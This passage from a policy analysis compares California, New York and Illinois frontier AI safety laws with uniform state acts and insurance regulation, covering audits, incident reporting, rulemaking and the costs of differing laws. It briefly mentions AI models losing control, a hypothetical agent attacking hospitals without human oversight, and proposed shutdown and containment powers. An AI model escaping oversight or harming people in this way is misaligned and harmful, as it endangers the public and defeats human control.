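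Illinois added a smaller requirement for the same purpose. Large developers must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then compare many releases without copying figures by hand, if developers use comparable measures.

### Objections to the audit, and the replies

The audit bill was opposed by technology trade groups, including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill still passed the Illinois House unanimously. In response to worries about the burden, the article says that the bill covers only the very largest developers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Build American AI, part of a political network backed by both OpenAI and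 Andreessen Horowitz, also expressed support, but only after the vote.

These endorsements are good evidence that the largest companies can afford an audit, but not that the audit will be effective, because a company would also endorse one it expected to pass without changing anything.

The more serious objection is that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where such standards exist. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, raised a related objection to two California bills on AI auditing. It said they would create a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, and so could add to fragmentation. If several states wrote their own audit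 rules, a developer could have to pay for several audits that cover the same questions in different formats.

Accounting history partly answers this concern. In the 1930s, federal law began to require independent audits of companies that sold securities to the public, but the accounting profession formally adopted its generally accepted standards only in the late 1940s. The early audits were uneven, and the first AI audits probably will be too. Illinois allowed 18 months between signing the law and the start of the audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers use the time to run a trial audit and fix the problems it reveals. If they do, the requirement will have changed how companies act before it takes effect.

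Some critics may worry that auditors will leak secrets or become a target for spies. To address this, the Act lets developers control how auditors handle material, but this weakens the auditors' access. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, thinks the audit requirement may also leave Illinois's law more exposed to a federal challenge than the laws of California and New York.

### When the strictest term applies everywhere

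A large developer could in theory write one framework for California and a more detailed one for New York, but it has little reason to. The framework has to cover all of its frontier models, and anyone could read both versions online and ask which one the company follows. Writing one document that meets the strictest wording is cheaper and safer. Cooley expects that developers can run a single compliance programme for California and New York if they allow for the differences between the two laws.

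The Illinois audit works the same way. A company has one framework and one set of internal controls, so an auditor can't examine only the part that protects people in Illinois. Avoiding Illinois would also be hard. Google could keep its selfie feature out of the state, but a frontier developer that refused customers there might still have to be audited, because Section 10 has no territorial limit.

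A strict term affects only its own state if a company can satisfy it with a separate filing. New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to the report sent to New York, so the developer in the example above could send that report at hour 82 and still wait until hour 370 to tell California. Some companies will send both reports on the same day, since the text is already written, but others will wait because California's attorney general has already sued one developer and a hurried report might contain an admission. The ownership statement and the fee are even easier to confine to New York, since companies have no reason to give California a statement or payment it doesn't require.

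A legislator who wants to change a developer's conduct everywhere will achieve more with a clause about the framework, the tests or the controls than with one about paperwork. A separate filing does little for people elsewhere, but it is what the state needs if the aim is to inform its own officials.

A strict state can also limit how far developers can rely on a weaker federal rule. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal rule that covers only incident reporting, though New York also requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, a federal standard can satisfy the whole Act, but only if it includes equivalent independent audits. This is still theoretical, as Davis Polk found no federal incident-reporting standard of this kind.

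### What California has done since the others copied it

California began adding to SB 53 a year after finishing it, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems and models. Analysts for the California State Assembly called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a company goes beyond minimum compliance. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. The register will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI supported both laws.

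California will have registered auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require a frontier developer to hire one. Illinois requires an audit but has no register, and it lets the developer judge whether an auditor is competent. Californian law doesn't require the Illinois audit, so the auditor presumably won't have to register in California. Developers might still prefer a registered firm because its report would be more credible. However, the Illinois duty begins a year before California's deadline for the register. In September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, which may close the gap.

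The larger change is still a proposal. On 18 November the state published recommendations that an expert group had advised on. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and maintain verified plans for containing their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

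Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits, has urged Newsom to call a special session so that the state can act sooner. The proposals could still fail or shrink, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did.

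If California does enact the new standards and tests, New York's 2027 law will reflect a 2025 idea of what developers owe. New Yorkers would still benefit from the California requirements, which, like California's framework duty, would protect people in every state. But New York's attorney general could not enforce them, and if California's law no longer applied, New York's would preserve only the older, weaker protection. Illinois would be in a better position because its law requires an audit, although auditors there would still be checking companies against their own promises.

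### What New York's office could change by rule

Amending a copied law takes time and votes. New York's legislature normally meets from January to June, so it may not respond to a July incident for half a year. The state's new office can write rules at any time, after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. The state's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that recognise federal reporting standards. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only legislators can change those definitions. The Illinois Act has no general rulemaking clause either, though the state's emergency agency can decide what additional information the disclosure statement must contain.

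New York's clause authorises rules to implement the Act and lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as providing information after a critical safety incident or sending frameworks to the office. MultiState notes that the original bill would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. A rule might give the office some of that access.

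The power covers information much better than it covers conduct, so New York could use it to keep up with only part of what California has proposed.

| California's proposal | What New York's Act has now | Could the office add it by rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Companies set their own | Probably not |
| Independent testing at every stage | Companies describe how they use outside evaluators | Probably not |
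| Reports on more kinds of incident | Mostly incidents that have hurt someone | Probably |
| Verified containment plans | Companies describe how they respond to incidents | It could probably require the plans, but not their verification |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Nothing | No |
| Caps on recursive self-improvement | Nothing | No |

In 1987 New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a public health council had written after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any. The legislature removed the audit and the deployment ban from the RAISE Act, so a developer would have a strong argument against a rule that put either of them back. A developer could also argue that the Act allows the office to "consider" additional requirements but not to impose them.

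A rule on incidents is the most promising use of the office's rulemaking power. The office can't rewrite the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, but it might require a separate report for losses of control that hurt nobody. OpenAI's 80 or more cases would then have been reportable in New York, whose law began as a copy of California's, while California still had no clear right to be told about them.

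The office could not change the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations by rule, because the legislature wrote it into the statute. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, more of those models could fall outside all three laws. From 2028 the office can recommend amendments in its annual report, a year after California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the same threshold.

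Rulemaking also depends on the governor, who appoints the superintendent of financial services, to whom the office answers. The Department of Financial Services has handled incident reports from banks and insurers for years under its cybersecurity rule, so it may write rules faster than a new agency would. But the Act permits the office to adopt rules without requiring it to, so a governor who wanted New York to do no more than California could leave the power unused.

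## What uniform acts show about identical laws

Each term that New York and Illinois added made their laws differ more from California's. By contrast, American lawyers have tried since the nineteenth century to get every state to pass certain laws in the same words, on the theory that this makes those laws more useful. The results help separate what identical wording does for companies from what it does for the people a law is meant to protect.

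### How the Uniform Law Commission works

In 1892, twelve members from seven states met in Saratoga, New York, and founded what is now the Uniform Law Commission. According to *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021), they feared that Congress would step in if state laws kept conflicting. Every state had joined by 1912. The states now appoint more than 300 lawyers as unpaid commissioners.

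A committee typically studies a proposed subject for at least a year. A drafting committee then works for at least two more years, in meetings that industry groups and other interested parties may attend. Commissioners debate the draft line by line at two annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote, and the act passes if a majority of the states present, and at least 20 states in all, approve it.

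An approved uniform act has no legal force until a legislature passes it, and legislators can amend it like any other bill. Wisconsin enacted 147 uniform or model acts between 1983 and early 2021, often after its state bar asked for changes. Gary and Rosenberg report that the changes are sometimes so extensive that the result no longer counts as the uniform act.

If the Uniform Law Commission began studying a uniform act on frontier AI now, it could hardly finish before late 2029. By contrast, the California text went from Newsom's signature to Pritzker's in just over nine months. The Commission's *Study Committees* page lists an AI project, but it concerns state governments' own use of the technology.

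### From the Commercial Code to a privacy act without a state

The Commission's greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which it wrote with the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, and approved in 1951. The Code covers sales of goods, cheques, secured loans and similar transactions. Every state eventually adopted at least part of it, although the drafters were troubled by how much the states changed it. Thanks to the Code, a furniture maker in North Carolina can sell to a shop in Oregon without first researching Oregon's sales law.

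In the 1990s the two bodies tried to add a chapter on software licences to the Code. Buyers of boxed software usually saw the licence only after paying and opening the package. The draft let sellers enforce such terms if the buyer accepted them by using the product, and gave a refund to buyers who refused them. Consumer groups, librarians, the film industry and the Federal Trade Commission criticised the project (Kobayashi and Ribstein 1999, *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*). In April 1999 the Institute and the Commission gave up on adding the chapter to the Code. That July the Commission alone approved it as the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act.

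Virginia and Maryland passed the act by April 2000, and no other state ever did. A software company could still apply it to customers in other states by writing into its licences that Virginia law governed them. To prevent this, Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia adopted identically worded "bomb shelter" statutes that void such clauses, according to WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground*. Claims Journal reported in 2003 that Vermont had become the fourth state to pass such a law.

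One state's rule can therefore reach people elsewhere through a company's contracts, just as SB 53's framework duty reaches them through a company's models. But people in other states have no reason to shield themselves from the framework duty, because it takes nothing away from them.

The Commission turned to privacy next, and in July 2021 it approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act by 52 votes to 1, with Maine opposed, according to Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021). (The District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands vote alongside the states.) The act let people see and correct the data a company held about them but gave them no right to have it deleted.

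No state appears to have enacted the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act. JD Supra lists bills to adopt it in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia. The District's bill went to a committee in November 2021, and Open States' *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021* (2021) lists no later action. Nebraska and Oklahoma later passed different privacy laws. According to the National Law Review, Oklahoma's law applies to companies that handle the data of 100,000 consumers, or of 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data. Virginia uses the same thresholds.

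The act failed partly because it came late and looked unfamiliar. California, Virginia and Colorado already had privacy laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law* warned that states wanting to match them might be slow to adopt something so different. Schroeder (2022), in *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy*, complained that the act deepened the split among the states. Consumer Reports' *The Uniform Law Commission privacy model bill is a disaster* objected that it exempted behavioural advertising and could be worse than doing nothing. After more than a year, bills had been introduced in only three places, and Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act No State Should Adopt* concluded that the Commission was the wrong body to propose a privacy law.

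Meanwhile, the lighter template from Washington state, which the Commission had no part in, spread to most states that now have a comprehensive privacy law. Kobayashi and Ribstein had described similar convergence in business law, where a bar association's model act on limited liability companies produced more uniformity than the Commission's act. Frontier AI laws are spreading the same way, with each legislature working from an earlier one's text.

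### What identical wording is good for

The main economic study of which uniform acts succeed is Ribstein and Kobayashi's *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996). They weighed the costs and benefits of uniformity in the areas the Commission's proposals covered, and compared the results with what state legislatures had adopted. States tended to adopt the proposals for which uniformity was worth having. But the Commission also promoted many acts that didn't need to be uniform, and its influence got some of them passed.

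The software act shows the limits of this finding, since political opposition can evidently defeat an act that passes the researchers' cost-benefit test. They considered software sales a kind of transaction for which uniformity is worthwhile, so their data seemed to predict wide adoption. But in 1999 they doubted that it would happen, because the act was so controversial and had lost the prestige of the Code, and they were right.

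The benefits that Kobayashi and Ribstein list are mostly savings. Buyers and sellers don't have to learn a new law for each transaction, and they can reuse standard forms. Court decisions in one state help explain the same words in another. Part-time legislators get the work of expert drafters for free. Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting* makes a similar point about California, where drafters may borrow a statute that "is working well in another jurisdiction". Hochul could not have known whether SB 53 was working well, because she proposed its text for New York before the law took effect.

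These savings matter most when people care more that everyone knows the rule than what it is. If a seller in Ohio and a buyer in Georgia both know who bears the loss when goods disappear in transit, they can insure the goods or adjust the price, whichever of them the law makes responsible. By contrast, a duty to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects New Yorkers only if it makes a company more careful, and enacting a weak duty in a second state does not make it stronger.

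Identical wording protects people directly when the harm comes from movement between states. Before the Uniform Child Custody Jurisdiction Act of 1968, a parent who lost custody could take the child to another state and ask a different judge for a better order. Each state that passed the act left one fewer place to do this, and eventually every state passed it. Frontier AI developers have hardly any such places to go, because SB 53 probably binds any developer that does business in California.

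Identical wording also helps officials. California and New York could add up their incident reports without reconciling two sets of categories, and a lawyer in one attorney general's office could adapt a complaint that the other drafted. In a letter that the Council of the District of Columbia (2021) published with its bill, supporters of the uniform privacy act said they expected state attorneys general to coordinate cases against companies that operate in several states. For frontier AI laws, the limits on what California may share reduce this benefit.

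Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that uniformity depends on how many transactions a law governs, not how many states have adopted it. By that measure, SB 53 had already given the largest developers a single national standard, so Hochul's rewrite saved them money only compared with the stricter bill New York's legislators had passed.

### Who shapes the shared text

Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The political economy of private legislatures*, doubted that uniform acts are the work of neutral experts. They modelled the Commission and the American Law Institute as legislatures, in which members have preferences and outside groups lobby, and worked out what rules would result.

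Their model predicts a strong bias towards existing law. If interest groups compete, the drafters adopt vague standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, and leave the hard choices to judges. If one group dominates, the drafters write clear rules that favour it, because those who know little about the subject depend on its information. Kobayashi and Ribstein cite the Code's rules on cheques and secured lending, which reflect the influence of banks and finance companies.

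Schwartz and Scott admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdote and impression, drawn from business law. Schwartz later noted in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures* that no critic had offered a theory that predicted the drafters' choices as accurately, though he was defending his own model. Neither scholar wanted to abolish the two bodies, but both thought private drafters should keep to subjects where society already agrees on the values at stake.

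SB 53 came from an elected legislature, but when other states copy it, the people who bargained over it in Sacramento shape those states' laws too, much as the drafters of a uniform law do. Kobayashi and Ribstein observe that lobbying the drafters of a uniform law may be more effective than lobbying state by state, since legislators who have committed themselves to uniformity are reluctant to depart from it. An AI company has the same reason to concentrate on the first state and then ask the others to match it. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that New York's move towards SB 53 was widely seen as a concession to the technology industry. New York gave up its deployment ban and its audit to match a bargain made in California, where New Yorkers had no vote. States can still depart from the shared text, as Illinois did when it added an audit.

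### If a California court rules first

When a legislature copies another state's statute, courts usually presume that it also adopted the meaning the other state's courts had already settled. In *Cathcart v. Robinson* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall treated English decisions about an English statute as part of what Americans had adopted with it. He wrote that later English decisions deserved respect but had no absolute authority.

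No court had interpreted SB 53 when New York amended its law in March 2026 or when Illinois enacted its own in July, so neither state inherited any rulings. A California decision in 2027 could persuade judges in New York and Illinois but would not bind them. If Michigan copied the same text in 2028, its courts would probably presume that its legislators had accepted the decision too, unless they wrote something different.

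Uniform acts usually include a clause telling judges to consider the need for uniformity among the states that have passed them. California wrote SB 53 for itself and included no such clause. New York's legislative findings may have a similar effect. Judges use findings to work out what a legislature intended, and Phillips-Robins and Singer describe most of New York's as the same as California's.

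California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "catastrophic risk", and its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to "a single incident". Suppose an AI agent acting without human oversight attacks twelve hospitals over a month, and six patients at each die or suffer serious injury, making 72 in all. If a California appeals court decided that a single incident means one event in one place, no hospital would come near the threshold, and developers could leave such a campaign out of their frameworks. Judges in New York and Illinois might well adopt the same reading, which would narrow all three laws. If the California court instead treated the whole campaign as one incident, that broader reading could spread just as easily.

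A ruling on what it means to follow one's own framework would probably matter more often. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its own reading of a sentence that it admitted was ambiguous. If a California court held that a developer complies when its reading of its framework is reasonable, the ruling could affect both lawsuits and audits in Illinois, which copied California's framework duty. An auditor there who has to decide whether a company "substantially complied" might apply the same lenient test. Because New York's law requires detail, its attorney general could get around the ruling by arguing that an ambiguous promise breaks New York law whatever the company meant by it.

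Companies would like the three states' courts to agree, but if the other courts follow the first to rule, the public's protection depends on that one court. Suppose each state's courts have a 40 per cent chance of choosing the stricter of two readings. If New York and Illinois follow California, the chance that at least one state adopts the strict reading is 40 per cent. If the three decide independently, it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. Because a developer has one framework for all its models, that framework would have to satisfy the strictest court.

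The second figure assumes that all three states litigate the question. That is optimistic, because the penalties are small and a settlement produces no ruling. Even in California, a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The shared body of case law that makes the Commercial Code useful comes from decades of private lawsuits, and frontier AI laws won't have those.

New York might also be able to use the outcome of a California case, whatever New York's judges thought of the reasoning. If a California court found, after a contested trial, that OpenAI had released a model without a safeguard that its framework required, New York could ask its own court not to let OpenAI argue the point again. California law has let people who weren't parties to a case hold the losing side to the court's findings since 1942, and other states generally give a judgment the effect it would have at home,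 though a judge can refuse if the result would be unfair. If OpenAI won, New York could still bring its own case, because it had not been a party to the first. A second law with the same duties therefore makes losing the first case worse for a company, without a matching benefit from winning.

### What differing state laws cost

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that companies can't afford to follow fifty different sets of rules. The best-known figures used to support this argument come from privacy.

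| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law (2019) | Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, for the state's Department of Justice | One-off cost of starting to comply | Up to $55 billion |
| One strict federal privacy law (2019) | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Yearly cost to the American economy | $122 billion |
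| Privacy laws in all fifty states (2022) | ITIF | Yearly cost that state laws impose outside their own borders | $98 billion to $112 billion |

The California estimate multiplied the number of businesses that might have to comply by a cost for each, from $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, wanted Congress to replace state privacy laws with a federal one. Its 2022 report warned of costs above $1 trillion over ten years if every state passed its own law, but only three had done so when it appeared.

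ITIF's two estimates cover different things, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. But the 2019 estimate, for a single national law, is larger than the estimate for fifty state laws. More than $100 billion of the 2019 estimate came from companies having less data and less effective advertising. Much of what people call the cost of a patchwork of state laws is therefore the cost of strict privacy rules, which companies would also bear under one federal statute.

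These estimates mostly don't apply to frontier AI laws, which don't restrict advertising or the use of customers' data and cover few companies. If each new state law cost ten large frontier developers $2 million a year each, the total would be $20 million, less than 0.05% of the $55 billion. The $2 million is the California study's figure for a big company to start complying with an entire privacy law.

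Companies can also reuse most of their compliance work. Even CCIA (2025), a technology trade association that objects to differing state privacy laws, acknowledges that the laws' similar definitions and duties let businesses "leverage compliance regimes across multiple states". The frontier laws are more alike than the privacy laws. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three frontier laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

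The Illinois audit and New York's fee are extra duties that would cost about as much under a single national law containing both. Having several laws adds the cost of duplicate incident reports, separate disclosure statements, and lawyers to track changes in each state. These added costs will fall hardest on smaller developers. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models may come from companies below the revenue threshold, which still owe some of the reports.

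The three laws may also diverge. Kobayashi and Ribstein point out that uniformity can decline while states revise a uniform act, because they don't all adopt the new version at once. This could begin in 2027 if California enacts the standards it proposed in November, but New York's copy of the old duties would then add little burden for developers beyond the filings.

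## What insurance model laws show about shared supervision

American insurance regulators also began by writing model laws for every state to copy. After many insurers failed in the 1980s, the regulators decided that matching laws were not enough and began inspecting one another's departments. California, New York and Illinois will soon have similar frontier AI laws, with a separate office in each state receiving reports. The experience of insurance regulators suggests what those offices could gain by working together and what can go wrong when one relies on another.

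### Why states regulate insurance

In 1869 the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. Two years later state insurance officials formed what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The Court ruled otherwise in 1944, but Congress returned regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Webel (2013), in *Insurance Agent Licensing*, notes that the major federal financial laws of 1999 and 2010 also recognised the states' leading role.

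The members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) are the heads of the insurance departments in the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the territories. They draft model laws in committees and vote on them, and each member then has to persuade their own legislature to pass them. Unlike the drafters of uniform acts, they will enforce the laws they write. But the NAIC cannot make a state adopt or enforce anything. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, concluded in *Insurance Regulation* (1991) that the association therefore could not run an effective national system for regulating insurers' solvency, meaning their ability to pay claims.

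Adoption still varies enormously from one model to the next, as NAIC (2026) counts show.

| Model law or amendment | Year the NAIC approved it | Jurisdictions that had adopted it by March 2026 | Does accreditation require the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the holding company act, on the finances of insurance groups | 2020 | 49 | Yes |
| Insurance Data Security Model Law | 2017 | 28 | No |
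| Pet Insurance Model Act | 2022 | 16 | No |
| Real Property Lender-Placed Insurance Model Act | 2021 | 3 | No |
| Amendments to the Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Model Act | 2023 | 0 | No |

The last column probably explains much of the difference. Accreditation is the NAIC's certification that a state's insurance department meets its standards, and a state needs a holding company act to get it. The 2020 amendments also spread because they helped American insurers with business in Europe avoid extra capital rules there. Accreditation doesn't automatically require every amendment to the act. So far, 28 jurisdictions have adopted a 2021 amendment on what happens when an insurer in a group fails.

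### The home state and the others

An insurer gets its charter from its home state and needs a licence from every other state where it sells. The home state's regulator approves its owners, analyses its accounts, examines its books and takes it over if it is failing. The other states typically rely on that work. This avoids much duplication, but a policyholder in Minnesota may then depend on officials in California whom she can't vote out.

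Executive Life, a Californian insurer, attracted customers with high returns and funded them with junk bonds, which made up 63 per cent of its assets in 1990. Fogel (1992), in *Insurer Failures*, told a congressional subcommittee that without sham reinsurance and borrowed funds the company and its New York subsidiary would have been insolvent as early as 1983. California and New York had evidence of insolvency for years before they took over the two insurers in April 1991. By September 1992, about 75,000 people with Executive Life annuities were receiving only 70 per cent of their benefits.

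Two regulators with a direct interest in the same group had therefore both failed, partly because they didn't share what they knew. New York examined the subsidiary's 1986 accounts but did not give other states the report until 1990. When California did its own 1987 examination, its latest on-site information about the subsidiary was more than three years old. Officials in Minnesota and New Jersey, who had no company of their own to inspect, told GAO they had trouble getting information from California. New York did eventually force its insurer to correct the reinsurance, while California was lenient with the parent.

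Michigan had done better with a much simpler rule. According to the Michigan Life and Health Insurance Guaranty Association's *Executive Life Insurance Company*, in 1984, seven years before the collapse, the state made Executive Life keep a special deposit for Michigan policyholders as a condition of its licence. Michigan's commissioner took charge of the deposit in 1991, and in 1999 two other insurers took over virtually all of the Michigan policies. Policyholders elsewhere went through a different plan. Because Michigan already had the money, it didn't need California to share information or admit a mistake. None of the three frontier AI laws requires a developer to set money aside for victims.

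### What a state must do to be accredited

In February 1990 John Dingell, a congressman from Michigan, published *Failed Promises*, a report on insurance company failures. It strengthened speculation that the federal government would take over insurance regulation from the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) had agreed on a set of standards the year before, and in June 1990 it began certifying the state insurance departments that met them.

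NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) sets out the current requirements. State law must cover 22 subjects for ordinary insurers, four more than in 2001. Regulators must have the power to see all of an insurer's records, question its staff under oath, require a minimum amount of capital, and order a company in financial danger to change how it operates. Insurers must hire independent accountants to audit them every year. For many of these subjects, the state must pass the NAIC's model law or something "substantially similar".

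The other parts cover how the department uses its powers. It must have enough qualified analysts and examiners, set minimum qualifications for its staff, review the weakest companies first, and act promptly on bad findings. The newest part covers licensing new insurers and vetting anyone who wants to buy one.

Every five years, a team of reviewers, usually three to eight people whom the NAIC pays by the hour, spends three to five days in a state's insurance department reading files on selected insurers and interviewing staff. At least one reviewer should be a former senior regulator with no stake in the outcome. A committee of regulators from other states then decides in private, and it can put the department on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation. The department also submits a self-evaluation each year.

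The NAIC cannot fine a state, but a state that loses its accreditation can expose its insurers to extra examinations. Each accredited state's law requires its regulator to examine every licensed insurer periodically, but lets the regulator accept a report from the insurer's home state instead if that state's department was accredited at the time. If Ohio lost its accreditation, an Ohio insurer licensed in 30 states could in principle face 29 more examinations. Insurers therefore have good reason to press their own legislators to pass the laws the NAIC requires for accreditation. They don't have this reason to press for the NAIC's pet insurance act, which accreditation does not require.

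New York was the first state to win accreditation, but the NAIC suspended it after the legislature declined to pass two of the required laws. Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners’ Group* (2009) reported that the state regained accreditation in September 2009, apparently after at least eight years without it. The suspension did not quickly make New York comply, perhaps because other states had little wish to re-examine insurers that a bigger department had already examined. All fifty states are now accredited. New York's insurance regulators have since become part of the Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new office for frontier AI.

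### What the reviewers missed

In 1991 Martin Frankel, a securities broker whom federal regulators were about to ban from his industry for life, secretly set up a trust that bought a small insurer in Tennessee. Over eight years the trust bought six more insurers based in other states. Frankel took their assets and sent each company monthly statements of bond trades that never happened. He stole more than $200 million. According to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2000), he was able to do this partly because regulators asked the buyers too few questions and examiners didn't check whether the bonds existed.

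Tennessee and Mississippi were both accredited in 1994, while Frankel was looting insurers in both states. Four completed examinations of his companies found no material weakness. In February 1999 an examiner working for Tennessee reported that the assets of one Frankel company were gone, but the state's insurance department did not take control of it. The department acted only after Mississippi, home to three of the insurers, raised concerns in May. By then Frankel had stolen another $50 million from other insurers and fled the country. He pleaded guilty in 2002.

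Mississippi's regulator was able to end the fraud because some of the insurers were based there and it could close them. A state that had only licensed the Tennessee insurer would probably have waited for Tennessee to act. For most of the eight years, though, having several regulators added nothing, because they all relied on the same kind of paperwork. Frontier AI supervision would have the same weakness if three states read the same developer's account of its own tests and none could verify it, because any error in that account would mislead all three.

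After the fraud became public, the NAIC's reviewers assessed both departments. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001) describes how they scored Tennessee in February 2000. On a scale of 0 to 5, the department received 4.24 for reporting serious problems to senior officials and 1.54 for acting on them. The system averaged all items with equal weight, so a high score for paperwork could offset a low score for failing to stop a theft. Tennessee averaged 2.98 for financial analysis and needed 3.0 to pass, though three of the five reviewers had individually passed it. Six months later the NAIC restored Tennessee's accreditation.

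Mississippi passed its review that December. The team leader's notes on one of the looted insurers recorded "no serious failing in regulatory duties". Tennessee's state auditors spent about a year examining the insurance department and described a gross regulatory breakdown. The NAIC replied that no system can guarantee the immediate detection of deliberate fraud, and that one company is a poor test of a whole department. That is a fair point about fraud in general, but GAO answered that this fraud had run for nearly eight years despite numerous red flags, and that both states had admitted to wider weaknesses.

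GAO had been sceptical of the programme from the start. Its April 1992 testimony, *Insurance Regulation*, credited the programme with spreading the NAIC's standards but found no proof that accredited departments regulated effectively. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1993) found that reviewers were interpreting the standards loosely and accrediting states with weak powers and practices. Of the 99 reviews that had come before the committee by July 2001, two ended in suspension. GAO also objected that the commissioners wrote the standards, ran the departments under review and judged the results.

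The figures support the accreditation programme more than that history suggests. GAO counted 276 insurer insolvencies from 1986 to 1992 and 109 from 1993 to 2000, a fall from about 39 a year to fewer than 14. But part of that fall was a return to normal after an unusually bad decade. Fogel reported that only about five life and health insurers a year had failed between 1975 and 1983, well before accreditation. The growth in staff is more convincing evidence. Accreditation gave legislatures a reason to pay for analysts they might otherwise have refused, and state departments went from 165 financial analysts in 1990 to 471 in 2000. NAIC officials attributed improvements in the departments' analysis to accreditation.

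The NAIC has also fixed some of what GAO criticised. Its 2001 standards did not test how well a department vetted the buyers of insurers, and weak vetting had let Frankel buy his. The newest part of the standards does test this. In 2001 a state needed only the legal power and a written policy to share confidential information, but now it must also show that it is willing to share it. The visits still last three to five days.

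### What a federal deadline achieved

Congress's threat to intervene was vague in 1990 but much more specific in 1999. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which mainly let banks, securities firms and insurers combine, also covered the licensing of insurance agents. At a U.S. House hearing, one member described a broker insuring a shipment from Ohio to New York, who needed a licence in every state the truck passed through, each with its own fees and training rules. Under the Act, a new national body would take over licensing agents who worked across state lines unless, within three years, a majority of the states (29, counting the District of Columbia and the territories) adopted uniform licensing laws or agreed to recognise one another's licences.

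The NAIC certified 35 states about two months before the deadline of 12 November 2002, according to Insurance Journal (2002). Its data security model law, which has no such deadline, has taken more than eight years to reach 28 jurisdictions.

The 35 states had met the test for recognising one another's licences, the easier of the two options, so they did not have to agree on what an agent should know or how to check an applicant's background. GAO (2009) found that recognition had improved but was still incomplete, partly because states disagreed over consumer protection. Congress passed a law to create the national body in 2015, but the body had no board for years afterwards. States that want to keep control of a field evidently do little more than they must to meet a deadline, so how much protection the public gets depends on the wording of the test.

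A nonbinding deadline had less effect. In 2017 the US Treasury urged states to adopt the NAIC's new data security law and recommended that Congress act if they had not produced uniform rules within five years. Five years later, fewer than half of the states had passed the law, and Congress did not act.

### From New York's cybersecurity rule to a model law

That data security law began with a rule that New York's Department of Financial Services put into force in March 2017 for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. Each firm has to assess its risks, run a written security programme, put a named officer in charge, and tell the department about a serious incident within 72 hours. A senior person must certify compliance every year, which makes it hard for executives to claim ignorance later.

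The NAIC approved its Insurance Data Security Model Law that autumn. It follows the New York rule so closely that the drafters added a note saying they intended a company that complied with New York's rule to comply with the model too. None of the frontier AI laws treats compliance with another state's law this way. Insurers that already did business in New York therefore had little more to do to comply with the model, so its adoption in other states mattered most for insurers that didn't.

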